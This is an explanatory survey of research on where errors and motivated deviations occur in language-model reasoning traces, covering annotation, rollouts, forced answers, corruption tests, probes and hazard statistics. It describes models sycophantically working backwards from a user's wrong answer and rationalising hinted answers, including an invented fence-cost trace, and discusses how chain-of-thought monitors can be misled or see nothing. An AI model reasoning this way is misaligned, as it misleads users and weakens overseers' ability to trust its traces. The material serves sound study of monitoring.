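# Where Errors and Motivated Deviations Occur in AI Reasoning Traces

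## Reasoning traces and the ways they go wrong

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working is called a reasoning trace, or by many researchers a chain of thought. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the model's input and output into a query (everything the model receives), the trace, and the answer. The trace may take a few lines for a school sum, but it can run to thousands of words for a competition problem, including false starts and revisions.

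A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can use a number from the third line of its trace in the thirtieth. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the trace as working memory, which current models need when a task requires a long enough chain of serial steps. The paper also warns that the trace is incomplete, because some of the computation behind an answer is never written down. An error in the trace can therefore spoil everything written after it, but the model may have gone wrong at a different point from where the error appears in the text.

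Studying where errors and motivated deviations occur requires the raw reasoning trace, but *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) notes that many closed models give users only a summary. Most of this research therefore uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and most of the models studied are small.

### What counts as a step

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a trace as a finite sequence of steps, τ = (τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_L), and checks it by running a verifier on every prefix, which consists of the problem plus the steps so far. A step's normalised position is its number divided by L, so the third step of ten is at 0.3.

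The notation does not specify where one step ends and the next begins, and there is no agreed rule. Belkhiter and colleagues split the trace at every blank line, and according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026) the vast majority of published work does the same. This rule is easy to apply and reproduce, but some models leave a blank line after every equation while others put several inferences in one paragraph. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encountered both patterns in *ProcessBench* and had a language model re-paragraph the solutions before human experts marked them. *Reasoning Jury* avoids this method for long traces because a language model may place the boundaries differently each time and may alter the text.

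Sentences are the main alternative. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) prefer them in *Thought Anchors* because a sentence is less likely than a paragraph to combine several pieces of reasoning. For an agent (a model that uses tools such as a command line), the natural step is an action.

### Tools for reading a trace

A verifier is any model or procedure that checks steps or answers for correctness. *OPV* (2025) distinguishes outcome verifiers, which compare only the final answer with the known solution, from process verifiers, which check the working. An outcome verifier takes little computing or expert time, but it passes bad working whenever the final answer is right. A process verifier can identify the faulty step, but it takes far more computing and expert time.

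Developers train a process reward model to score each step of a reasoning trace. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained theirs to predict whether each step was correct, as soon as the step ended, and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. Developers can use such scores to pick the best of many attempts or as a reward in further training. The meaning of a score depends on the training data. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish a step's validity (it contains no error) from its utility (it helps to reach the right answer), and developers train process reward models on either.

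Monitors instead watch for misconduct or bias. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) frames the task as predicting some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a particular hint. A monitor may read the model's trace, actions and final output, as well as its activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations. Because the model produces activations while processing the query, a probe can make a prediction before the trace begins.

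Rollouts test how a step in a trace affects the model's answer. The researcher cuts the trace after that step, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts how often each answer appears. Comparing rollouts with and without a given sentence shows how much that sentence changes the results. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, calls a sentence an anchor if it shifts the share of correct answers by at least a set threshold. A related method that takes less compute is the forced answer, where the researcher stops the trace and makes the model answer immediately.

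### Errors and motivated deviations

The familiar kind of error is an honest one, in which the model tries to solve the problem and gets a step wrong. Zheng and colleagues list four typical kinds: mathematical errors such as a bad calculation, logical errors such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that the solution needs. They ask only for the earliest error because the steps after it can be hard to classify. If a step gives x = 2 where x should be 3, and the next five steps apply correct algebra to the 2, the step that gives 2 is clearly wrong, but it is unclear whether the next five are right or wrong. The first error is the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it.

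Some annotators also label the steps after an error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, allows a step to pass if it only restates an earlier mistake. If a step uses the mistake as a premise, the benchmark counts it as wrong and gives it the original error's type.

A sycophantic turn is the point where a model moves towards a user's mistaken view. Duszenko counts agreement as sycophancy only if the model could have answered correctly without the user's suggestion. This condition excludes cases where a model accepts the user's answer but could not have solved the problem itself. The fault in those cases is ignorance, which needs a different remedy.

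A cue-driven deviation comes from a hint or some other feature of the prompt that has no bearing on the problem. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use three kinds of hint: an expert's supposed opinion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier reply, and a tag in the prompt's markup that names the "correct" choice. The expert's opinion resembles a user's suggestion, so the border between the two categories is not sharp. They put each question to the model with and without the hint. A case is motivated if the model switches to the hinted choice, resistant if it keeps its original answer despite the hint, and aligned if it would have picked the hinted choice anyway.

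That definition compares the answers of two runs and does not require the trace to contain a mistake. This is the main way motivated deviations, a term that covers both sycophantic turns and cue-driven deviations, differ from errors. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, borrow from psychology an account of motivated reasoning in which the reasoner has an outcome in view and works towards it, for example by stressing the reasons in favour and playing down the reasons against. A reasoner can do this even when all of those reasons are true.

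Some motivated traces contain false steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, in a prompt that also contains the line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may work correctly until the last step and then copy the 32, an error that readers can catch by adding the three lengths. But Barez and colleagues observe that a model can rationalise a biased answer without inserting an unsound step. Wherever several choices are defensible, it can also pick the one that leads to the favoured answer.

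### One fence, two traces

The two traces in the table below respond to an invented problem about the cost of a fence. The fence is straight, 60 metres long, and has a post every 5 metres. Posts cost £8 each and wire costs £2 a metre. The natural reading is that there is a post at both ends, so the fence needs 13 posts and costs £224 in total. The first trace responds to the question alone. The second responds to the same question from a user who adds that their own answer is £216.

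| Step | Bare question | User suggests £216 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cost is the posts plus the wire. | The cost is the posts plus the wire. |
| 2 | Count the posts, price them, then add the wire. | Count the posts, price them, then add the wire. |
| 3 | 60 ÷ 5 = 12, so there are 12 posts. **(first error)** | 60 ÷ 5 = 12 gaps, which means 13 posts if both ends stand free. |
| 4 | 12 posts at £8 cost £96. | The user has £216. Without £120 for wire that leaves £96, or 12 posts. **(sycophantic turn)** |
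| 5 | 60 metres of wire at £2 cost £120. | A fence that starts at a wall needs no post at that end. |
| 6 | The total is £216. | The question does not mention what stands at either end. |
| 7 | Test the count on a 10-metre fence: posts at 0, 5 and 10 make 3, but 10 ÷ 5 = 2. **(exposure point)** | Garden fences often start at the house, so a wall at one end is a reasonable reading. |
| 8 | So the division counts gaps, and 12 gaps need 13 posts. **(correction)** | On that reading there are 12 posts, which cost £96. |
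| 9 | 13 posts cost £104, and 104 + 120 = 224. **(answer settles)** | 96 + 120 = 216. |
| 10 | The fence costs £224. | The fence costs £216, as the user found. |

In the first trace, the division in step 3 is correct, but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Steps 4 and 6 do correct arithmetic on an incorrect count, and under the AudioProcessBench rule both would be considered wrong because they inherit the error. Step 5 doesn't use the count and is correct.

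The exposure point is the step at which an earlier error first becomes visible to a checker, so it depends on the checker. Someone who knows the fence-post puzzle objects at step 3, while someone who follows the arithmetic and accepts whatever looks plausible sees no problem until step 7, where two counts of the same short fence disagree. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the general problem that a step can look acceptable given everything before it and still contain a defect that only the next step reveals.

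An agent can take many steps between making an error and showing any visible sign of it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran a command to change directory at its second step. The command failed without any message, and the agent carried on as if it had worked, building a website in the wrong place. By step 6 it was fully committed to that directory. The first visible sign came at step 23, when another tool reported that there was no repository there.

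The commitment boundary is the step after which a model forced to answer would always give the same answer as its final one. Unlike the other points, it can't be identified just by reading the trace. The table lists it as step 9, where £224 first appears, but a model that could do the last sum without writing it down would already have settled on the answer at step 8.

The second trace starts better than the first, since step 3 gets the posts right. It changes direction at step 4, where a correct calculation works backwards from the user's total to the number of posts that would produce it. The steps after that supply a reason for the number. Fences do sometimes start at walls, and the question doesn't specify what is at the ends, but a strict annotator might still object to step 7 as an unwarranted assumption. Whether that counts as an error depends on the labelling convention. *LeanPRM*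 (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only where it affects the validity of the solution. Even the strict annotator's flag would come three steps after the trace began working backwards.

Checking whether the trace accurately reflects the model's reasoning would not help either. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose judging traces by their validity and by their faithfulness, which is roughly how well the text reflects what the model relied on. The steered trace could score fairly well on both, since it even cites the user's figure. Howe and Carroll make the more general point that a trace can be a perfectly faithful record of motivated reasoning.

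A hidden cue would leave less evidence in the trace. If £216 were in a tag in the prompt's markup instead of in the user's message, and the trace lacked step 4 and the last four words of step 10, the rest would read as a slightly fussy solution with an odd focus on walls.

A model can also go wrong by stopping early. Suppose it writes the first trace as far as step 6, gets £216, and stops because the user suggested the same figure. The error in step 3 is an honest mistake. The bias, if there is one, lies in skipping the check, so there is no step in the trace to mark as biased. A model that never checks its work would write the same six steps even without the user's suggestion. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's terms, that second model is aligned and the first is motivated, and the only way to tell them apart is to run the question again without the suggestion.

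### What depends on the position

A developer who wants to train on these traces has to decide which steps to label. Lightman and colleagues label a solution only up to its first incorrect step. In the first fence trace, steps 1 and 2 would be labelled correct and step 3 incorrect, so the check in step 7 and the repair in step 8 would get no credit, although they corrected the answer. Rewarding only the final answer would credit every step, including the mistaken step 3. In the steered trace, it would penalise the three sound opening steps along with the turn, while step labelling may penalise nothing.

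Whoever runs a monitor has to decide how early to trust its verdict. After step 6 of the first trace, it looks safe to predict a wrong answer, but two steps later that prediction is mistaken. In the steered trace, the monitor has nothing to detect before step 4. Waiting provides more evidence, but it also exposes the monitor to the model's complete argument for the wall, which a weak monitor may accept. If the model is an agent, it may also have acted by then.

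If a checker can examine only one step of the first trace, step 3 is the best choice, because step 5 would pass and step 4 would pass any test of its arithmetic. The checker wouldn't know this in advance, but if first errors tend to fall in a particular stretch of the trace, the checker can start there. For the steered trace, asking the question again without the £216 is more useful than checking a step.

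## How positions are measured and what distorts them

In the first fence trace, an annotator looking for the earliest mistake marks step 3, where the model miscounts the posts. Forced answers put the commitment boundary at step 8 or 9. Rollouts might single out neither, because the model's chance of reaching £224 is about the same before and after the miscount if it nearly always runs the check in step 7. These methods are all reasonable, but they locate different events and go wrong in different ways.

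### Marking the first error

The most direct method is to read the trace and mark the earliest wrong step. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level mathematics and added a fourth and fifth when the three disagreed. They kept a solution only if three experts reached the same verdict, and discarded about 30%. Among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on only 67% for grade-school problems and 48% for the hardest olympiad set. The published positions therefore exclude errors whose location remained in dispute.

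Agreement was lower still in physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators marked 18 step-numbered solutions to very hard questions. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step and 64% to within one step. *AudioProcessBench* reports over 95% agreement on error positions, but that figure comes from traces on which two language models had already agreed about every step.

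Some of the disagreement comes from how studies define an error. Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim stated as true in the trace, even if a later step corrects it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as invalid only if its error prevents the model from reaching the correct answer. Step 3 of the fence trace is an error only under the first definition.

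Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, as the judge, with some human checking. Model judges make large studies affordable, but the information a judge is given affects where it places the error. Yeadon and colleagues showed eight models the same traces with and without the reference answer. When given an answer certified as correct, the models located the first error exactly in 38% of faulty traces, up from 26%. They also placed it too late more often (35% of cases, up from 21%), as one would expect if they were working backwards from the conclusion.

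A wrong reference answer distorts measured positions more. When Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the judge models that a false answer was correct, the share of sound traces that the models flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the judges named a step before the conclusion, locating an error that did not exist. This can also happen by accident, since 16 of the 99 benchmark questions that the team reviewed closely had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective.

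Judging one step at a time also lets false alarms accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of sound steps will flag at least one step in about 60% of sound 30-step traces. The earliest flag counts as the first error, so a false alarm before the real error makes the recorded position too early. Missed errors can also skew recorded positions early. In *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark that combines text and images, models searching for the correct line of reasoning did worse the later the error came. A judge with that weakness would undercount late errors.

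### Rollouts from successive prefixes

Rollouts need no verdict on whether a step is right. Let A(k) be the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer when the model continues from the first k steps. Duszenko, who adapts the method of *Thought Anchors*, defines the importance of step k as the accuracy from the prefix without it minus the accuracy from the prefix with it:

importance(k) = A(k − 1) − A(k)

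A positive value means that the step made a correct answer less likely. To measure how likely a correct answer is without the step, the researcher has the model generate freely from the point just before it, rather than deleting the step and keeping the rest.

In the sum over a trace of T steps, every term except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

[A(0) − A(1)] + [A(1) − A(2)] + … + [A(T − 1) − A(T)] = A(0) − A(T)

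Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time, and its accuracy over a five-step trace goes 0.70, 0.70, 0.65, 0.20, 0.30, 0. The importances of the steps are 0, 0.05, 0.45, −0.10 and 0.30, which add up to 0.70. A trace that ends in a wrong answer always has A(T) = 0, so its importances add up to the model's accuracy before it wrote anything.

This sum can be used to check published counts. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors, each a drop of at least 0.5, in a set of 509 traces. Accuracy can fall by at most 1 over a whole trace, so a trace can contain more than two such drops only if accuracy rises between them. The traces average nearly three anchors each, so accuracy must have collapsed and recovered repeatedly in many of them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single sentence commits the model to an answer.

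Sampling error also limits what rollouts can locate. With 20 rollouts per prefix, as Duszenko uses, and a true accuracy of 0.5, the standard error of A(k) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.11. Importance is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 0.16, and its 95% range is roughly ±0.31. A sentence with no effect would cross the 0.5 threshold about once in 450 times. At 0.1, the lowest threshold Duszenko tries, 64% of such sentences would cross. Because consecutive steps share an estimate, an A(k) that comes out too low makes step k look harmful and step k + 1 look helpful.

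Bogdan and colleagues use 100 rollouts, which reduces the standard error to about 0.07. They compare the distributions of final answers with and without a sentence using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), so a shift from one wrong answer to another also counts. The simple formula gives an essential sentence a score close to zero if the model nearly always writes the same thing at that point, because restarting there reproduces the sentence. To correct for this, they keep only the rollouts in which the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original.

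This method takes a lot of compute. The traces average 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts per sentence would mean over 14,000 per trace. The main analysis covers only 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They come from ten competition problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. This range makes sense because accuracy can't change much on a problem the model always or never solves, but it leaves open whether traces from easier or harder problems have the same structure.

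In those traces, sentences that plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, affected the answer more than sentences that calculate. Rollouts therefore tend to point to an earlier step than annotation would, such as the decision to use a bad method rather than the line where that method produces a wrong number.

### Forced answers

A forced answer takes a few tokens, and a rollout takes thousands. Bogdan and colleagues tried both methods on the same traces, and sentences that do calculations ranked as most important under the forced-answer method. One of their problems, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why. The model is heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal first, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Rollout accuracy jumps at sentence 13, while forced-answer accuracy there is zero because the trace contains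 the plan but not yet the calculation.

Forcing an answer therefore finds the point where the model can state its answer, which may be long after the step that made that answer likely. The method also assumes that the model stops reasoning when told to, but *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it often doesn't.

Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish their trace and begin the answer. Some methods save compute by inserting this marker early, which cuts the trace short. Koh and colleagues tested two of these methods on four open-weight models and five benchmarks, and counted how often the model later wrote a second end marker, a sign that it had gone on reasoning inside the answer. Averaged over the benchmarks, this happened in 1% to 3% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-14B, 16% to 28% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B,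 and 23% to 34% for QwQ-32B. On competition mathematics, the distilled 14B model never wrote a second marker when it had ended the trace itself. It rarely wrote one when the cut removed less than a fifth of the trace, but did so about 40% of the time when the cut removed nine tenths or more.

The text before the second marker contained many instances of "Wait", the usual sign of a model checking itself, and the text after it contained almost none. The extra reasoning also affected the answers. When Koh and colleagues made the 14B model attend more strongly to the inserted marker, most of that reasoning disappeared, and accuracy on the affected competition problems fell from 92% to 80%.

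This matters most for claims that a model had its answer early, because early cuts fail most often. A model forced to answer a tenth of the way through its trace may keep reasoning after the cut and base its answer on that reasoning, which makes the commitment boundary look earlier than it is.

The wording of the demand strongly affects the failure rate. In the 14B model, a phrase announcing the answer just before the marker cut the rate from 16% to 0.1%, and opening the answer box straight after the marker cut it to under 2%. Bogdan and colleagues' forced answers begin with an open box, so the problem probably affects them little. Forbidding a second marker doesn't solve the problem. It made the answers longer and less accurate, so a missing second marker doesn't prove that the model stopped.

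### Corrupting chosen steps

In a corruption test, researchers replace a step with a wrong one and measure how far accuracy falls. A large fall seems to show that the model's computation depended on that step. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) argues that on many benchmarks a large fall mostly shows where the answer is written.

Garcia gave models grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark together with complete worked solutions, and corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution. The solutions end with the line "The answer is X". A second version left out only that line. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100 problems with the line and 300 without it.

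| Solution given to the model | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% |
| Without the answer line | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% |

Without the answer line, the loss from corrupting the last third falls from 76 points to 4, and the middle third becomes the most sensitive. The first row alone would suggest instead that the important computation takes place near the end.

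Garcia also paired both sound and corrupted reasoning with right and wrong final answer lines. The 3B model's accuracy was 95% when corrupted reasoning ended with the right answer and 40% when sound reasoning ended with a wrong one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 99% and 35%. The models were largely copying the last line. This shows how they read a finished solution, not how they write one. When Garcia stopped the 3B model during its own reasoning, it had the right answer 2% of the time after one step and 27% after three, compared with 56% at the end.

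Removing a line can itself lower accuracy. In Qwen 2.5-7B, replacing it with a neutral filler sentence cut accuracy on the intact solutions from 61% to 27%. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats, where replacing the line reduced the loss from corrupting the last third from 97 points to 11. Larger models also copied the line less often. Given sound reasoning and a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the line every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. Garcia tested no closed models, but most position studies use small open-weight ones. For such studies, Garcia recommends checking that the model can't answer from the question alone, recording where the solution states its answer, and corrupting every region instead of one.

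In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupt a step 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through a trace, delete everything after it, and make the model continue, so the model doesn't see the original ending. The text it continues from can still contain an answer, because one of their corruptions asserts a wrong answer outright. Position is also confounded with the amount of work left, since a model usually has more chances to notice a false step at 25% than at 75%.

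Their results also depend heavily on the judge. They sorted over 21,000 continuations by whether the model followed the false step, silently ignored it, or openly corrected it. Across four versions of the judge's instructions, the share of continuations ending in error stayed the same, but among the rest, the share classified as "silently ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%. The error counts are therefore much more reliable here than the counts of how the model responded to the false step.

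No corruption test shows where a model makes its own mistakes. It shows what happens after somebody else has put one there.

### Probes

A probe locates where a property becomes readable from the model's activations. Duszenko trains probes to tell anchors from other sentences, using the activations at the last token of each sentence. The labels come from the rollouts, so the rollouts' sampling error carries over to the probes.

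Bad labels can make a probe look better than it is. Jia and Mu first labelled their continuations by keyword, for example by counting "wait" as a correction, and their probe reached 99.9% accuracy. With labels from a language model, the same kind of probe reached 75.0% on the same activations. The keyword labels reflected the type of corruption, which the probe could easily read from the activations.

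A probe may also detect information that the model does not use to produce its answer. In more than 11,000 generations, Jia and Mu pushed the model's activations along the direction their probe had found, and the model's behaviour did not flip. Pushing along eight directions at once flipped about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the false step.

Probing a model's activations and reading the text of its trace can also give different results. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), pairs of language-model judges agreed on about 80% of cases, but their majority verdict matched the activation-based labels in only 24%. Part of this gap arises because the judges gave each trace one label, while the activation method labelled every step, and one trace can contribute dozens of steps. Even so, high agreement among text judges doesn't show that they detect what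 a probe detects.

### Why first errors pile up early

Even accurate positions are easy to misread. A trace can make its first error at step 50 only if it got through the first 49 steps without one, and few may do so. The hazard corrects for this by measuring the chance of a first error at each step among traces with no earlier error.

Take 1,000 traces of 100 steps each, with a constant hazard of 6%. No step is riskier than any other.

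| Steps | Traces with no error so far | First errors in this stretch | Hazard per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 461 | 6% |
| 11–20 | 539 | 249 | 6% |
| 21–30 | 290 | 134 | 6% |
| 31–100 | 156 | 154 | 6% |

Suppose every step in a 100-step trace has the same 6% chance of introducing the first error. The share of traces that fail within 30 steps is then 1 − 0.94³⁰, or 84%. About 0.2% of traces never fail, so the first 30% of the trace contains about 85% of all first errors. Zhu and colleagues' finding that over 85% of failure onsets fall in the first 30% therefore does not by itself show that early steps are more likely to go wrong than later ones.

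A constant hazard can't explain every such result, however. At 6% per step, only 2 traces in 1,000 finish without an error. At 1%, 37% finish without one, and only 41% of first errors fall in the first 30 steps. If a model often produces clean traces of this length and its errors are still concentrated in the early steps, those steps probably are riskier. A study that looks only at failed traces can't distinguish this from a constant hazard, because it leaves out how many traces had no error.

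Under a constant hazard, first errors are most common at step 1. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found a peak at steps 3 to 5 across 14 models and took it as evidence that early divergences are the main cause of failure. The rise to that peak suggests that the hazard increases over the first few steps, perhaps because a trace often opens by restating the problem. The decline after the peak might only reflect that fewer traces are still free of error.

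Pooling easy and hard problems can also make a model look more reliable at later steps, even when the hazard on each problem stays constant. Suppose half the problems have a hazard of 20% per step and the other half 2%. The average hazard is 11% at step 1. By step 11, most traces on the hard problems have already failed, and the average over the surviving traces is 4%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the hazard of a particular run from the average over all runs that have survived so far.

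In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a general result about the curves that researchers fit to agents' success on tasks of different lengths. A curve that seems to show a falling hazard can come from tasks whose hazards are constant or even rising. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these cases because they show how much of the variation lies between tasks.

Short tasks may also be a poor guide to the early steps of long ones. In four experiments by Zhao on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect.

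The hazard counts only first errors, partly because the steps after a first error are hard to label. Counting all errors would also mix the risk of going wrong with the tendency of errors to lead to more errors. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models that had to keep track of a changing state made an error in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and in 8.9% of steps after a wrong one.

### Length, step size and hidden traces

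Normalised positions make traces of different lengths comparable, but an error may itself change the length of a trace. An error at step 20 of a 40-step trace sits at 50%. If the error makes the model repeat itself and the trace runs to 120 steps, the same error sits at 17%. Zhu and colleagues found that failing traces were longer than successful ones, mostly because of what the model wrote after the error. The early error positions they reported are therefore partly a result of this extra text.

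An error can also appear later in a trace if it makes the model stop early. For example, if an error at step 20 leads a model to stop at step 25, the error's position is 80%. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared wrong traces from Llama3-8B with correct ones from Qwen3-14B on the same logic problems, and the wrong ones were about half as long. But the difference in length did not appear between models of the same family, so it may reflect the two models' styles more than failure.

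Output limits also distort normalised positions, because when a trace is cut off, the length its positions are divided by depends on the researcher's settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), the token budget cut off 36% of the reference traces, and a larger budget reduced this to 3.2%. Raw step numbers avoid all these problems, and reporting them alongside normalised positions lets readers see how much of the pattern comes from length.

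Step size also changes positions. If the model had written the first three steps of the fence trace as one paragraph, a rule that splits at blank lines would put the miscount at step 1 of 8, or 0.125, instead of 0.3. Hazards grow with step size, since a paragraph of five sentences with a 1.2% risk each has a hazard of about 6%. When importance is measured with rollouts, the importance of a merged step is the sum of the importances of its sentences. Two sentences that each lower accuracy by 0.3 would fall short of a threshold of 0.5 separately but count as an anchor if merged into one paragraph, while opposite effects would cancel out.

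Most of these methods can't be used on closed models. A user who sees only a summary of the trace can't restart the model from a given step or read its activations, and a position in the summary may not match a position in the trace. Yeadon and colleagues studied three closed models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by asking them to return their working as numbered steps. The annotators could locate errors only in that working, so they would have missed any mistake that a model made and repaired in its hidden trace.

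## Where the first reasoning error falls

Zhu and colleagues make the clearest claim that errors start early, finding that over 85% of failure onsets fall in the first 30% of the trace. Their traces come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, working on problems from two American high-school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. They split each trace into segments at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge the segments. In 43.5% of the failing traces, only one segment was invalid. They conclude that a few early turns in the reasoning cause most failures, rather than difficulty building up evenly along the trace.

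### What counts as an onset

An onset is an invalid segment that directly follows a valid one. The judge assesses each segment against the problem and the segments before it, so correct algebra on a wrong number can pass as valid. A trace can therefore continue for thousands of tokens after its mistake and still contain only one invalid segment. It can also have several onsets. If the verdicts are valid, invalid, valid, invalid, the trace has two onsets, but only the earlier one is a first error. An error in the opening segment has no valid segment before it, so on a strict reading it doesn't count as an onset.

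Counting onsets instead of traces can raise or lower the 85% figure. Later onsets within a trace can lower it, but traces with many onsets get more weight, which can raise it if those onsets are early. If one trace has nine onsets, all early, and another has a single late one, 90% of the onsets are early but only half of the first errors are. The effect is probably modest here because most failing traces in this study had few invalid segments.

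Because only fatal errors count, a trace can contain a plain mistake and still have no onset. In a trace that Zhu and colleagues present as a success, the model multiplies 6,084 by 1,269 and gets 7,718,596, which is 2,000 too low. It then mistakes the resulting difference for the perfect square that the correct product would have given, and reaches the right answer. A ProcessBench annotator would still mark the multiplication as an error.

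### How length inflates the early share

In one of the printed failures, the first error looks early mainly because the trace continues for so long after it. The model works correctly through a geometry problem as far as a quadratic equation, then takes the size of the numbers as a sign that something is wrong. It spends the rest of the trace rechecking and switching methods until it runs out of tokens.

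The study capped output at 10,000 tokens, and the model's traces on the 2024 AIME averaged 8,900. The wrong traces were longer than the correct ones, so they must have averaged at least 8,900, and many probably hit the cap. For those that did, "the first 30%" means the first 3,000 tokens.

The accuracy figures in the same paper allow a rough test of whether the early steps were riskier. The model solved 57% of the 40 AMC problems, 20% of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 13% of the 30 from 2025, or about a third overall. Suppose that every step carries the same hazard, that a share c of traces get through without a fatal error, and that an error stretches a trace to m times its normal length. As long as 0.3m is no more than 1, the share of first errors in the first 30% of failing traces is roughly

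(1 − c^(0.3m)) / (1 − c)

With c at one third, this gives:

| Length of a failing trace relative to normal (m) | First errors in the first 30% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 2.5 | 84% |
| 3 | 94% |

Stretching failed traces by a factor of 2.5 would produce almost the whole result without any extra risk of error at the start. That factor is plausible because traces on the AMC problems averaged 5,800 tokens, and if the wrong ones averaged 8,900, the right ones averaged about 3,500. The calculation is crude because it uses the same hazard and normal length for every problem, but a higher hazard for hard problems would raise the early share further.

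### Uncertainty and restarts at the onset

Zhu and colleagues also made two measurements that don't depend on where the onset falls in the trace. The first uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Average entropy was sharply higher in the onset segment than in its neighbours, and invalid segments had higher entropy overall (p < 0.001). GUARD, the correction method they propose, uses such spikes as its trigger.

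They also restarted the model from the last valid segment before each onset and sampled several continuations. In over 20% of failing traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. This share depends on how many continuations they sampled, which the paper doesn't state. If each continuation had a 5% chance of reaching the correct answer, at least one would reach it 19% of the time with 4 continuations and 56% of the time with 16.

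In most of the failures, no sampled continuation succeeded, even though the model started from a segment that the judge had passed. The model probably would not have solved these problems even without the error at the marked step. It solves AIME problems less than a fifth of the time, so it was likely to fail somewhere, and the judge marked the first place where it did.

### Short solutions in ProcessBench

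Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from solutions by twelve models of the Qwen and Llama families, and most have fewer than ten steps. In one example, the task is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but in its third step it states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. Expert annotators marked that step as the error.

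The benchmark draws on grade-school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH) and olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Zheng and colleagues report that a large proportion of first errors fall in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 2 to 6 on the olympiad sets. These steps make up much of the solution, so the errors are not as early as they sound. The table compares these ranges with an even spread of first errors, calculated from the published length bands (under 5 steps, 5 to 9, 10 to 14, and 15 or more).

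| Problem set | Average steps in faulty solutions | Average steps in correct solutions | Steps with many first errors | Share expected there if every step were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 5.1 | 1–4 | 65–86% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 6.0 | 1–4 | 55–78% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 8.7 | 2–6 | 41–70% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 7.4 | 2–6 | 43–72% |

On GSM8K, 38% of the faulty solutions have four steps or fewer, so their first error must fall within the first four steps. A large share of errors in these ranges is therefore not evidence that early steps are riskier. The ranges also end 59% to 75% of the way through the average faulty solution, whereas Zhu and colleagues found most of their onsets in the first 30%.

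Length distorts these positions less. Faulty solutions are only 2% to 16% longer than correct ones, probably because most of these models write out a solution without long rounds of rechecking. The hazard is harder to estimate because Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, so the share of error-free solutions in the benchmark partly reflects that choice.

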